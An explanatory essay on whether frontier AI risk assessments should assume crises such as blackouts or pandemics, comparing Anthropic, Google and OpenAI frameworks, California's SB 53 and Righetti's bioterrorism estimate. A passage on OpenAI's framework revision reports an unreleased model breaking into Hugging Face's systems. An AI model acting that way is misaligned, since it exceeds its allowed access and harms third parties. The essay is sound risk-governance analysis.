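# Should risk assessments of frontier AI models assume a world already in crisis?

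## What a frontier risk assessment measures and where the state of the world comes in

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. They use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. Most large developers describe this process in a published document, usually called a frontier safety framework. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, and by mid-2025 more than a dozen companies had one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

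Any risk assessment of a frontier model rests on assumptions about the world in which people will use it. Some concern technology, such as which other AI models an attacker could use. Others concern society, such as whether hospitals have free beds, the electricity works, and the police and government can respond. A pandemic, a war or a long power failure would undermine the assumptions about society but leave the technology mostly unchanged. Whether assessors should assume such a crisis depends on what the assessment measures.

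In an imagined case, a small group wants to contaminate a town's drinking water by breaking into the computers that run the local water utility. In one version, the group attacks in an ordinary week. In the other, the region has been without mains electricity for ten days, and the utility runs its pumps and control computers on generators. The group, its plan and the AI model it uses are the same in both. The case is not based on a real incident, and all its numbers are invented.

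### The steps of an assessment

Assessors begin with threat modelling, a practice that AI developers took from cybersecurity and national security. They work out who might use a model to do damage and by what steps. They can start from a catastrophe and ask how a model might help cause it, or start from the model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them; the Forum recommends doing both. Someone attacking the water utility might get into the network, learn how the control software works, change the chemical treatment, and keep the staff from noticing until the water reaches people's taps. The analysts then look for the steps that defeat most would-be attackers today, because those are the steps where help from a model would matter.

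*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader planning stage in general risk management, which includes an account of the external context, meaning later uses of the system and the wider social, economic and political conditions. Assessors could already record the state of the world as part of that account.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can cause severe harm or help someone else cause it. Developers might give the model a mock control network and count how often it gets in. They might also give volunteers the same task with and without the model. The difference in their results is the uplift, or how much more a person can do with the model. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that both kinds of test establish only a lower bound on ability,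 since a tester who fails to draw out a skill has not shown that the model lacks it.

The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said that stronger safeguards are needed. For the imagined attack, the threshold might be that the model lets people with ordinary computing skills do what now takes a team of specialists. Because tests can miss abilities, a careful developer leaves a safety margin and acts before the result reaches the threshold. The size of this margin varies between companies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues write in the April 2026 version of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents call for.

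If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists several against weapons-related misuse: filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, vetting of users whom the company exempts from them, and protection against theft of the model. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and the developer has to judge whether it is acceptable. The Forum names three inputs to that judgement: the capability assessment, the expected effectiveness of the safeguards, and "societal resilience". It does not define the last term, which would presumably include a town's ability to get through a week of unsafe water. That ability is much lower on the tenth day of a blackout.

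The last step is deciding whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Developers may weigh benefits as well as dangers here. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, requires the company to explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified.

### Why a test score is not yet a risk

Suppose the model breaks into the mock network in 70% of attempts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows international standards in defining risk as the combination of the likelihood of harm and its severity. The 70% describes the model but gives neither the likelihood nor the severity of harm. Other industries set limits on risk itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators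 treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year.

AI developers mostly set their limits on capability instead, and Koessler and colleagues think this is right for now because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They advise developers to decide first how much risk is tolerable, then model how the AI system could lead to harm, and work backwards to the capability at which the risk would become too great. This process builds a model of the world into the capability threshold, a model that may be missing from thresholds chosen without this work. Ziosi and colleagues object that thresholds in current use often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape, meaning who is likely to attack and how.

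The water utility shows how much these outside factors can matter. Multiply the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the number of people a successful attack would harm, and the product is the expected harm. The model's contribution to each attempt is then

(chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × people harmed by a success.

| | Ordinary week | Tenth day of a blackout |
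|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the model | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of success with the model | 5% | 10% |
| People seriously harmed by a success, beyond those the blackout harms anyway | 10 | 500 |
| Extra people harmed per attempt because of the model | 0.3 | 30 |

The model is the same in both columns, and its score on the mock network would be too. The chance of success doubles because the utility is short of staff and the people on shift are busy fuelling generators, so an odd reading goes unexamined for longer. The number of people harmed rises much more. In an ordinary week, a laboratory confirms the contamination within hours, the town hears about it by phone and radio, tankers arrive from the next district, and the hospital treats whoever falls ill. Ten days into a blackout, the laboratory may be shut and the phones dead, the tankers are needed everywhere at once, and the hospital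 is rationing its own power. Recovery is also slower, so people drink contaminated water for longer.

The table leaves out the number of attempts, which a crisis could raise or lower. An extortionist or a hostile state might attack during the blackout because the town is desperate, while a local group might be unable to attack because it has lost its own electricity and internet connection. If attempts fell to a tenth of their usual number, the model's contribution to the risk in that week would be ten times the ordinary figure instead of a hundred times. The attack could also become harder, since a utility that had switched off its control computers and was turning valves by hand would leave a remote intruder nothing to break into. Determining which of these effects is strongest takes evidence about real crises as well as arithmetic.

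Severity also affects whether a scenario gets assessed at all. Developers reserve their frameworks for very large-scale harm, and the Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. Ten people made ill by tap water fall far short of that threshold, and five hundred still fall short, but the same attack during the same blackout in a large city might reach it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the argument for this as being that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but he thinks the company needs to deal with them anyway. How well that argument holds depends on what else is going wrong when an attack happens.

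### Baselines for technology and for society

The figures in the last row of the table are marginal risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, and its size depends heavily on the baseline chosen. The paper lists several baselines in use: what humans can do unaided, the world as it was at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. To measure how much danger its model adds, a developer has to say what people could already do without the model.

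An assessment's technology baseline is the set of tools it assumes people already have. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by allowing attackers only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose a competitor's model already raises the attackers' chance of success in an ordinary week from 2% to 5%. A new model with the same ability adds nothing against a post-AI baseline, but still adds three percentage points against a pre-AI baseline, as before. The Forum warns that moving baselines may lead to "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little risk to cross a threshold but the total grows.

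Absolute risk is meant to cover that total. Anthropic's February report gives two assessments for each danger. The marginal assessment covers what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the absolute assessment covers the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. The new model in the example would have zero marginal risk relative to its competitor's model, but its absolute risk would still include all the harm such models make possible. The term has more than one meaning, however. Williams and colleagues use "absolute risk" for the total amount of risk, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses it for the risk left after safeguards, which is also called residual risk.

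None of these measures specifies the condition of the town. The state of health services, infrastructure, policing and government that an assessment assumes is its societal baseline. Holding attackers' tools at their 2023 level, for example, does not determine whether the hospital has power. The two columns of the table share a technology baseline but differ in their societal baseline, and that difference changes the result by a factor of a hundred. Wisakanto and colleagues complain more generally that AI assessments often fail to document the assumptions they depend on, so nobody can check how widely the safety claims apply.

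A developer that assumes a crisis has to assume it both with and without the model. An attempt with the model during the blackout harms 50 people on average (10% of 500), while an attempt without it in an ordinary week harms 0.2 (2% of 10). The difference, 49.8, overstates how much harm the model adds, because the blackout alone would have raised the harm per attempt from 0.2 to 20. The model adds the remaining 30. This figure is a conditional risk, which means it is calculated on the assumption that a stated condition holds and does not measure how likely that condition is.

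### Three questions and four answers

"Should the assessment assume a crisis?" can mean at least three things, and a person could reasonably say yes to one and no to another.

Assuming a blackout usually gives a developer no reason to test a model differently, because the model's skill at breaking into a control network is the same whether or not the town has electricity. But a crisis can require new tests if it gives attackers new tasks. For example, if the utility has improvised a backup system, that system may have weak points that no existing test covers, and the developer would need a new test to find out whether the model can exploit them.

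Assuming a crisis can also mean setting thresholds as if one were under way, while leaving the tests unchanged. Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most one extra person harmed per attempt. In an ordinary week, when a success harms 10 people, a model could raise the chance of success by up to ten percentage points. During the blackout, when a success harms 500, it could add at most 0.2 points. The imagined model adds three points in the ordinary week and six in the blackout, so it passes under the first assumption and fails under the second. Some existing limits already depend on who is exposed. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter ones for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

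It can also mean reassessing when a crisis arrives, which works only if the developer notices the change and can still do something about it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten its filters on the second day of the blackout, but if it has released open weights (the model's parameters, which anyone can download), it cannot take them back.

The question of which societal baseline to assume has four possible answers. Their figures come from the table, with the added assumptions that long blackouts take up one week in a thousand and that attempts are equally frequent in all weeks.

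- Developers can assume ordinary conditions, and put the model's contribution at 0.3 people per attempt.
- They can average over good and bad conditions, weighting each by how often it occurs, which gives about 0.33.
- They can always assume bad conditions, and use 30 for every decision, including those they take in quiet times.
- They can reassess when conditions change, working with 0.3 until a blackout begins and with 30 for as long as it lasts.

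## What current frameworks and laws assume about the world

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not say in their frameworks which of these four answers they use. All three name the technology they compare a model against, sometimes specifying the year, but none says whether its assessment assumes working hospitals, power grids and police. In a few passages, usually while explaining some other decision, the companies come close to a societal baseline by relying on society being able to respond to an attack.

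The companies revise these documents often. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July, as the newest. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most serious dangers, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal duties.

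OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might reach the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI discussed the computing environments in which it trains and tests its models, and later wrote that the new version should better reflect the environments in which models operate. Two weeks after that post, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI still used the existing thresholds and placed Astra at the highest one.

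Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have frameworks too. According to the Frontier Model Forum, every member's framework covers at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in dangerous ways. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one source of its criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

| Document | Comparison used for biological and chemical weapons | Scale of harm |
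|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 (for new weapons) | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse (for new weapons) |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | A world without generative AI | "Severe", with no figure |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Tools available in 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
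| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tools available in 2021 | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |

### Dated tools, undated society

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if it would let a well-funded team, including people with recent PhDs, design and deploy a weapon for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world where the best available AI models are those from 2023. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

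These comparisons change only the technology available. Anthropic imagines a world without recent AI models and leaves the rest undescribed. OpenAI takes only the tools from 2021, the second year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals in many countries were overloaded. Readers would still assume that the novice in its comparison is living under ordinary conditions rather than under a lockdown.

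Leaving out the possibility of a crisis may do little harm when a threshold concerns whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. The novice's success depends mainly on the novice, the model and the laboratory. A crisis could affect it, for instance by closing laboratories or interrupting supplies, but most of the effect of a crisis comes later, when people fall ill and need treatment.

Cybersecurity is different because an attack's success depends on the particular defender. A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI repeats both standards in its governance framework.

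A target stays hardened only if someone keeps up its defences. The water utility in the earlier example may no longer qualify on the tenth day of a blackout, if its staff have postponed security updates and connected an old backup computer to keep the pumps running. A model that fails against hardened targets, and so stays below that part of the threshold, might still break into the utility's systems. OpenAI does not specify how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target is, or whether the standard allows for a defender in a crisis.

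### Allowing for what competitors do

The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways of setting a baseline and doesn't choose between them. A fixed baseline stays at the level of risk on a chosen date. A moving baseline follows the risk that already exists, so the developer counts only the risk its own model adds. The Forum considers fixed baselines clear and consistent, but warns that they could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Moving baselines let developers respond to changes around them, but they allow the "risk creep" described earlier.

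In practice, the three companies mostly use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and a moving one to decide whether those safeguards are sufficient. Google, for example, defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, but considers which other models are publicly available when it later judges the residual risk. Google reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to add much risk if a competitor's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards.

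OpenAI's more detailed rule lets it lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

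Anthropic reorganised its whole policy around this problem in February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

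The new policy does attach conditions to arguments about marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

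Some of Anthropic's other commitments, on models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, become stricter depending on what competitors do. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying its work if necessary.

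Researchers at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the February change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they would still rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it will not keep.

Developers can evidently write outside events into their rules in some detail when they think those events matter. They have chosen to cover changes in competitors' behaviour, and under OpenAI's rule such a change can only loosen the safeguards. The reasoning is that attackers who can use a competitor's unguarded model as a substitute gain less from getting past OpenAI's safeguards. A pandemic or a blackout also makes the world more dangerous, but it gives attackers no such substitute, so the same reasoning would not justify weaker safeguards. In the water-utility example, safeguards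 prevent far more harm during the blackout than in an ordinary week.

### Where the companies rely on society

Google makes the most explicit use of society's ability to cope. For each of its main capability thresholds, it uses a scale from the research institute RAND to recommend how well developers should protect a model's weights, or parameters, against theft. Its three misuse thresholds carry the same recommendation, a little above the scale's second level, but for different reasons.

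Google writes that a model that greatly helped with cyberattacks might attract well-resourced states. It concludes that the benefits of higher security probably don't justify the harm to innovation, given the potential for automated defence and "social adaptation" after a theft. For models that could manipulate people on a large scale, it cites the slower pace of the harm and the "viability of social defenses". Defences against some biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are hard to build, so the theft of a model that helped with them could be highly damaging. Google still recommends the same level of security for these models, because the people they would help most are unlikely to be the most capable thieves.

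Google therefore accepts less protection against theft partly because it expects society to adapt. That expectation looks less reliable in a war or a long power failure. A utility struggling to keep its generators fuelled will not install new cyber defences quickly, and people who have lost their phones and internet connections have fewer ways to check a rumour. Google does not discuss such crises, though it may adjust the recommended levels if its understanding of the risks changes.

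Google's framework also considers the "historical incidence and severity of related events" when judging residual risk. The phrase could cover past epidemics or grid failures, but Google's example is how often people are likely to attempt misuse of models at a given level. If the data suggest many attempts, the safeguards have to be stronger. Most such data would come from ordinary times, which are more common, and might be a poor guide to attackers' behaviour in a crisis.

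Google could also take a crisis into account when a model reaches one of its thresholds. It may choose specific safeguards in light of the threat landscape at the time, and a war could well change who is attacking and why. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google deems its risk acceptable on the ground that it lacks the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. That reasoning would hold in a crisis only if the crisis did not lower the ability an attacker needs.

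One of OpenAI's five criteria for deciding which dangers to track depends on society's ability to respond. The harm must be felt immediately, or be impossible to prevent once under way because no feasible remedy exists. Whether a remedy is feasible depends on who is available to carry it out, so slow contamination of a town's water could fail the criterion in an ordinary week but meet it on the tenth day of a blackout.

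OpenAI already assumes that society has weak defences against new pathogens. It writes that a weapon in the most dangerous class could kill millions of people and significantly disrupt public life, "with few available societal safeguards". An assessment that starts from this view has less to gain from adding a crisis, because it already assumes those defences are weak. OpenAI says it should help to improve pandemic preparedness, among other things, if a model reaches that level.

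OpenAI's framework makes a more optimistic assumption about nuclear weapons. OpenAI concentrates its safeguards on biological and chemical threats, and points out that anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon faces large physical barriers, such as getting fissile material. The difficulty of getting that material depends on governments guarding their stocks, and a government that had lost control of part of its territory might be unable to do so.

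Anthropic mostly treats the breakdown of society as something AI could cause. Its examples of catastrophic harm include the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", but it does not discuss releasing a model when those systems are already unstable. Its plan for new biological and chemical weapons includes advising policymakers on how to detect and respond to such threats early, which would help only if the authorities could act on the advice. Every risk report must also cover any other considerations material to the analysis. Anthropic could discuss the state of hospitals there, but no rule requires it to.

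The claim that frameworks fix the technology baseline and leave the societal baseline unstated is thus broadly right about these companies. The technology baseline is fixed for some thresholds, but it changes when the companies judge safeguards. The companies do not state a societal baseline, but they partly imply one through their expectations about public defences, available remedies and guarded materials.

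### The 50-death limit

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI's governance framework, written partly to comply, covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will add duties for large developers when they take effect at the start of 2027.

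Suppose an attack leaves 100 people needing intensive care, and 20 of them die in a normal week but 60 die when the hospitals are full. With these invented numbers, whether the same attack with the same model exceeds a limit of 50 deaths depends on how full the hospitals are.

Averaging would hide this. If hospitals are full in one week out of ten and attackers strike at random, the average toll is 24 deaths (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60), less than half the limit, even though one attack in ten exceeds it. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, the chance of one that kills more than 50 people is 0.1% a year, or the full 1% if the attackers wait until the hospitals are full. It is unclear from OpenAI's definition whether either figure is a "material" risk, and a developer that assumed normal conditions would put the chance of more than 50 deaths at zero.

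SB 53 itself counts serious injuries together with deaths. The attack in the example would exceed the law's limit in any week, because it seriously harms 100 people whether or not they survive. When injuries count, whether an event exceeds the limit depends less on the state of the hospitals, but a crisis can still change how many people are hurt. A chemical release might seriously injure 40 people in a normal week and 120 during a blackout that delays the warning.

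Full hospitals also make it harder to say what caused the deaths. Forty of the 60 people who die in the crisis would have lived if enough beds had been free, so a developer might attribute their deaths to the pandemic. OpenAI's wording is probably more naturally read as counting all 60, since the model needs only to contribute materially to the deaths. A developer that assumed normal conditions would not face this question.

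The same problem arises at higher limits. If a crisis triples the number of deaths, an attack that would have killed 700 people kills 2,100 and reaches the "thousands" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Google distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm without giving numbers for either. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, only for models that reach a threshold for severe harm. A crisis could turn significant harm into severe harm while the model stays in the category with lighter requirements.

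Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 also depends on the state of the world. The pandemic's damage depended on how many hospital beds countries had, how well governments responded and how soon vaccines arrived, as well as on the virus itself. A pathogen less harmful than COVID-19 under 2019 conditions might do as much damage if it spread while hospitals were already treating victims of another epidemic.

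Some definitions of catastrophe take the state of society into account. The Frontier Model Forum quotes the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, which defines a catastrophic incident by "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" that severely affect the population, infrastructure or government functions, among other things. An attack that a well-supplied city could cope with might meet this definition in a city already short of doctors and electricity. The definition is less precise than a threshold of more than 50 deaths, because two assessors can more easily disagree about what counts as extraordinary.

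### Conditions that could undo a decision

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a chance to consider a crisis before it happens. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. They also agree to build safety margins into their decisions and to record the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

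In its governance framework, OpenAI promises to document, for each model it accepts, why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Pandemics and long power failures are foreseeable in the ordinary sense, even though nobody can say when the next one will start. OpenAI could therefore list overloaded hospitals as one of these conditions, but the wording does not require it.

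For models covered by the AI Act, OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that increase risk, and serious incidents, rather than a crisis in the wider world. Separately, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A blackout does not change a model's capabilities, so this review might not prompt an update. The broader duty to update a report when the basis for accepting the risks is undermined might still apply.

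OpenAI's safety margin also concerns the model. Its example is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. Such a margin does not directly protect against underestimating how many people an attack would kill.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must publish an additional analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Both triggers are changes in the models, so an outbreak of war would not require a new analysis, though Anthropic reserves the right to pause in circumstances its policy does not cover. A ten-day blackout could begin and end between two reports, while a pandemic like COVID-19 would last through several.

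Google's wording is broader. Google may revise its assessment of residual risk after a release, based on monitoring and on incidents in the areas its framework covers, and it wants to detect "substantial changes that invalidate our risk assessment". A crisis could be such a change. But the sources Google names would mostly show how people are using models, so an assessor would have to look elsewhere to learn that a region's hospitals were full.

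Developers can also act on events without waiting for a scheduled review. After the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Those events came from its own models, which its people and software were already monitoring. Neither its framework nor Anthropic's or Google's includes comparable monitoring of hospitals or power grids.

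## A worked example: how a crisis changes an estimate of bioterrorism risk

The water-utility example used invented numbers, but a published estimate exists for biological attacks. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), GovAI researcher Righetti uses a simple formula to estimate how many people would die if an AI model passed certain tests of biological skill and its developer added no safeguards. Changing the formula's inputs one at a time gives a rough idea of how much a crisis would matter. Righetti does not consider a crisis, so every crisis figure derived from his formula is an inference.

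He covers only attacks in which "lone wolves" cause an epidemic. Lone wolves are individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and he defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. Because he leaves out larger groups, states and non-contagious weapons, he suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such an AI model.

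### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti starts with the number of people who have a relevant education and enough money to try. He multiplies that number by the share who could do the laboratory work, by the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles and the police, and by the share who would attempt such an attack in a given year. That gives the expected number of attacks per year. Multiplying by the chance that an attack starts an epidemic gives the yearly chance of an epidemic, and multiplying that by the deaths in an average epidemic gives expected deaths per year. Expected deaths are an average over many possible years, and most of those years would have no such epidemic.

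In the table, the three figures in a cell are for biologists with a laboratory PhD, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

| Parameter | Without new AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| Share of those who would get past other obstacles | 67%; 26%; 26% | Same |
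| People per million who would try in a year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | Same |
| Deaths in an average epidemic | 2.5 million | Same |

The inputs come from case studies, interviews, comparisons with other crimes and technical tasks, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) published that survey separately in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Righetti rates the evidence as good for the number of people and deaths per epidemic, but poor for laboratory success, willingness to attack and the chance that an attack starts an epidemic.

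The right-hand column describes an AI model with two test results. In a randomised trial, the share of science and engineering graduates who complete a demanding piece of laboratory work in three months is ten percentage points higher with the model than in the control group. The model also helps such graduates write plans that a panel from the national-security community rates as satisfactory. The control group has the internet and AI models from about 2023, so Righetti fixes the technology baseline at nearly the same point as Anthropic does. He gives all participants basic laboratory access and a budget, but doesn't specify what is happening outside the laboratory.

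Righetti's summary tables mislabel the third parameter as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". Elsewhere he treats the same figures as the share who succeed. The matching section of his second appendix is headed "Operational Success", and he gives trained biologists the higher number because he thinks they would cope better. The arithmetic also supports this reading, since multiplying the first three rows gives about 1.1 million capable people in the AI scenario if the figures are success rates, close to the 981,000 that Righetti reports, and about 3.1 million if they are failure rates. The difference matters for a crisis because weaker policing should raise a success rate and lower a failure rate. Righetti also gives the figure for less-trained people as 50% in one place in the text and 33% in the executive summary, but 26% fits his results best.

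### What AI adds in ordinary times

Righetti estimates that, without new AI help, 89,000 people could succeed if they tried, and the chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker is 0.15% a year. He estimates that AI help would raise the number of capable people about elevenfold and the yearly chance of an epidemic about sevenfold, to roughly 1%. The chance rises less because most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and he thinks biologists are several times more likely to try.

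Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti's 90% range is 1,200 to 305,000. His figures are medians from simulations in which each input varies over its plausible range, so the central values in the table do not multiply out exactly. For example, a 1% chance of 2.5 million deaths gives 25,000 expected deaths, but his median is 14,000. This mismatch does not affect the crisis calculation, because multiplying the result of every simulation by the same factor also multiplies the median by that factor.

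Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work in March and April 2025. Righetti asked them to spend about five hours on it, and they gave their own estimates for every parameter and for the final results. Their median estimate for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI help, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Among the six experts alone, the median for deaths rose much less, from 5,000 to 7,000. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before answering, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. The larger survey is a better check because its participants had not seen his estimates. On the most similar question, its median for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.3% to about 2%. Righetti suspects that his own figure is lower partly because the survey also counted laboratory accidents.

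### Which parameters a crisis could move

The number of people with the right education would change slowly in any crisis. A pandemic might increase it over several years. *Going Viral* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek, 2022) notes that countries built laboratories and trained staff in response to COVID-19, but warns against exaggerating how much of that knowledge would help an attacker. A deep recession could have the opposite effect by leaving fewer people with the money.

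Righetti defines laboratory success as success in a working laboratory without police interference, so a crisis has little effect on that parameter. A crisis could still affect how long people keep trying. He estimates that of those who put in a month of effort, only about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Ackerman and his colleagues note that lockdowns gave terrorist groups spare time to build their abilities, but that illness and death also weakened them.

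A crisis is more likely to affect an attacker's chance of getting past practical obstacles. Police enforcing a curfew have less time to investigate a suspicious purchase, but closed borders and empty warehouses make everything harder to obtain. In the AI scenario, even removing every failure at this stage would make attacks only a little over three times as frequent. A real crisis would fall far short of that, because many of the failures are the attacker's own mistakes, which would happen regardless of policing.

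Willingness to attack, the parameter on which COVID-19 offers direct evidence, has no such ceiling. Righetti remarks that the pandemic does not seem to have made biological weapons more salient to ISIS and al-Qaeda. He relies on RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* (2022), which examined what the two groups said about COVID-19 and found "no causal relationship between the pandemic and any heightened interest". Both groups had shown some interest in biological weapons in earlier years but ended up using conventional ones. RAND considers it possible but unlikely that either will pursue biological weapons, because they are difficult to make and easier alternatives exist.

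Ackerman and his colleagues looked at a wider range of attackers and similarly concluded that the pandemic "probably has not moved the needle much". They rated each type of terrorist before and after the pandemic on a five-step scale from very low to very high, and no rating changed by more than one step. Interest in contagious weapons rose among apocalyptic cults, some environmental extremists and parts of the extreme right. It fell or stayed level among most others, who had just seen a disease spread through every country, including among people they might hope to win over.

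Not everyone agreed with RAND. Taylor & Francis' October 2020 press release, *COVID-19 a “golden opportunity” for terror organisations to intensify their propaganda*, publicised a study of terrorism since the start of the pandemic and added that ISIS had shown interest in biological warfare. HSToday's 2026 commentary, *Artificial Intelligence, Ebola, and the Rising Threat of Jihadi Bioterrorism*, treats the weaknesses that COVID-19 exposed as a blueprint for future attackers. An interest in biological weapons is compatible with RAND's finding, though, because RAND asked whether the pandemic had increased that interest.

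This evidence supports leaving willingness unchanged when the crisis is a pandemic. But it mostly concerns organisations, so it is weaker support for Righetti's estimate, which models individuals, who have fewer comrades to worry about infecting. It also covers only one pandemic and no wars. Righetti warns that terrorism comes in waves, and cites jihadist attacks in the West, which rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s. If a war tripled the number of lone attackers who wanted to start an epidemic, expected deaths would also triple, apart from any effect the war had on hospitals.

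Righetti estimates the chance that an attack starts an epidemic by multiplying three rough guesses: a 40% chance that something suitable exists, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it, and an 80% chance that the outbreak then takes hold. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. Quarantines and other containment efforts affect only the last guess. If they failed completely, 80% would become 100% and the product would rise from 16% to 20%, an increase of a quarter. Even complete failure adds so little because Righetti already expects containment to fail four times out of five when nothing else is going wrong.

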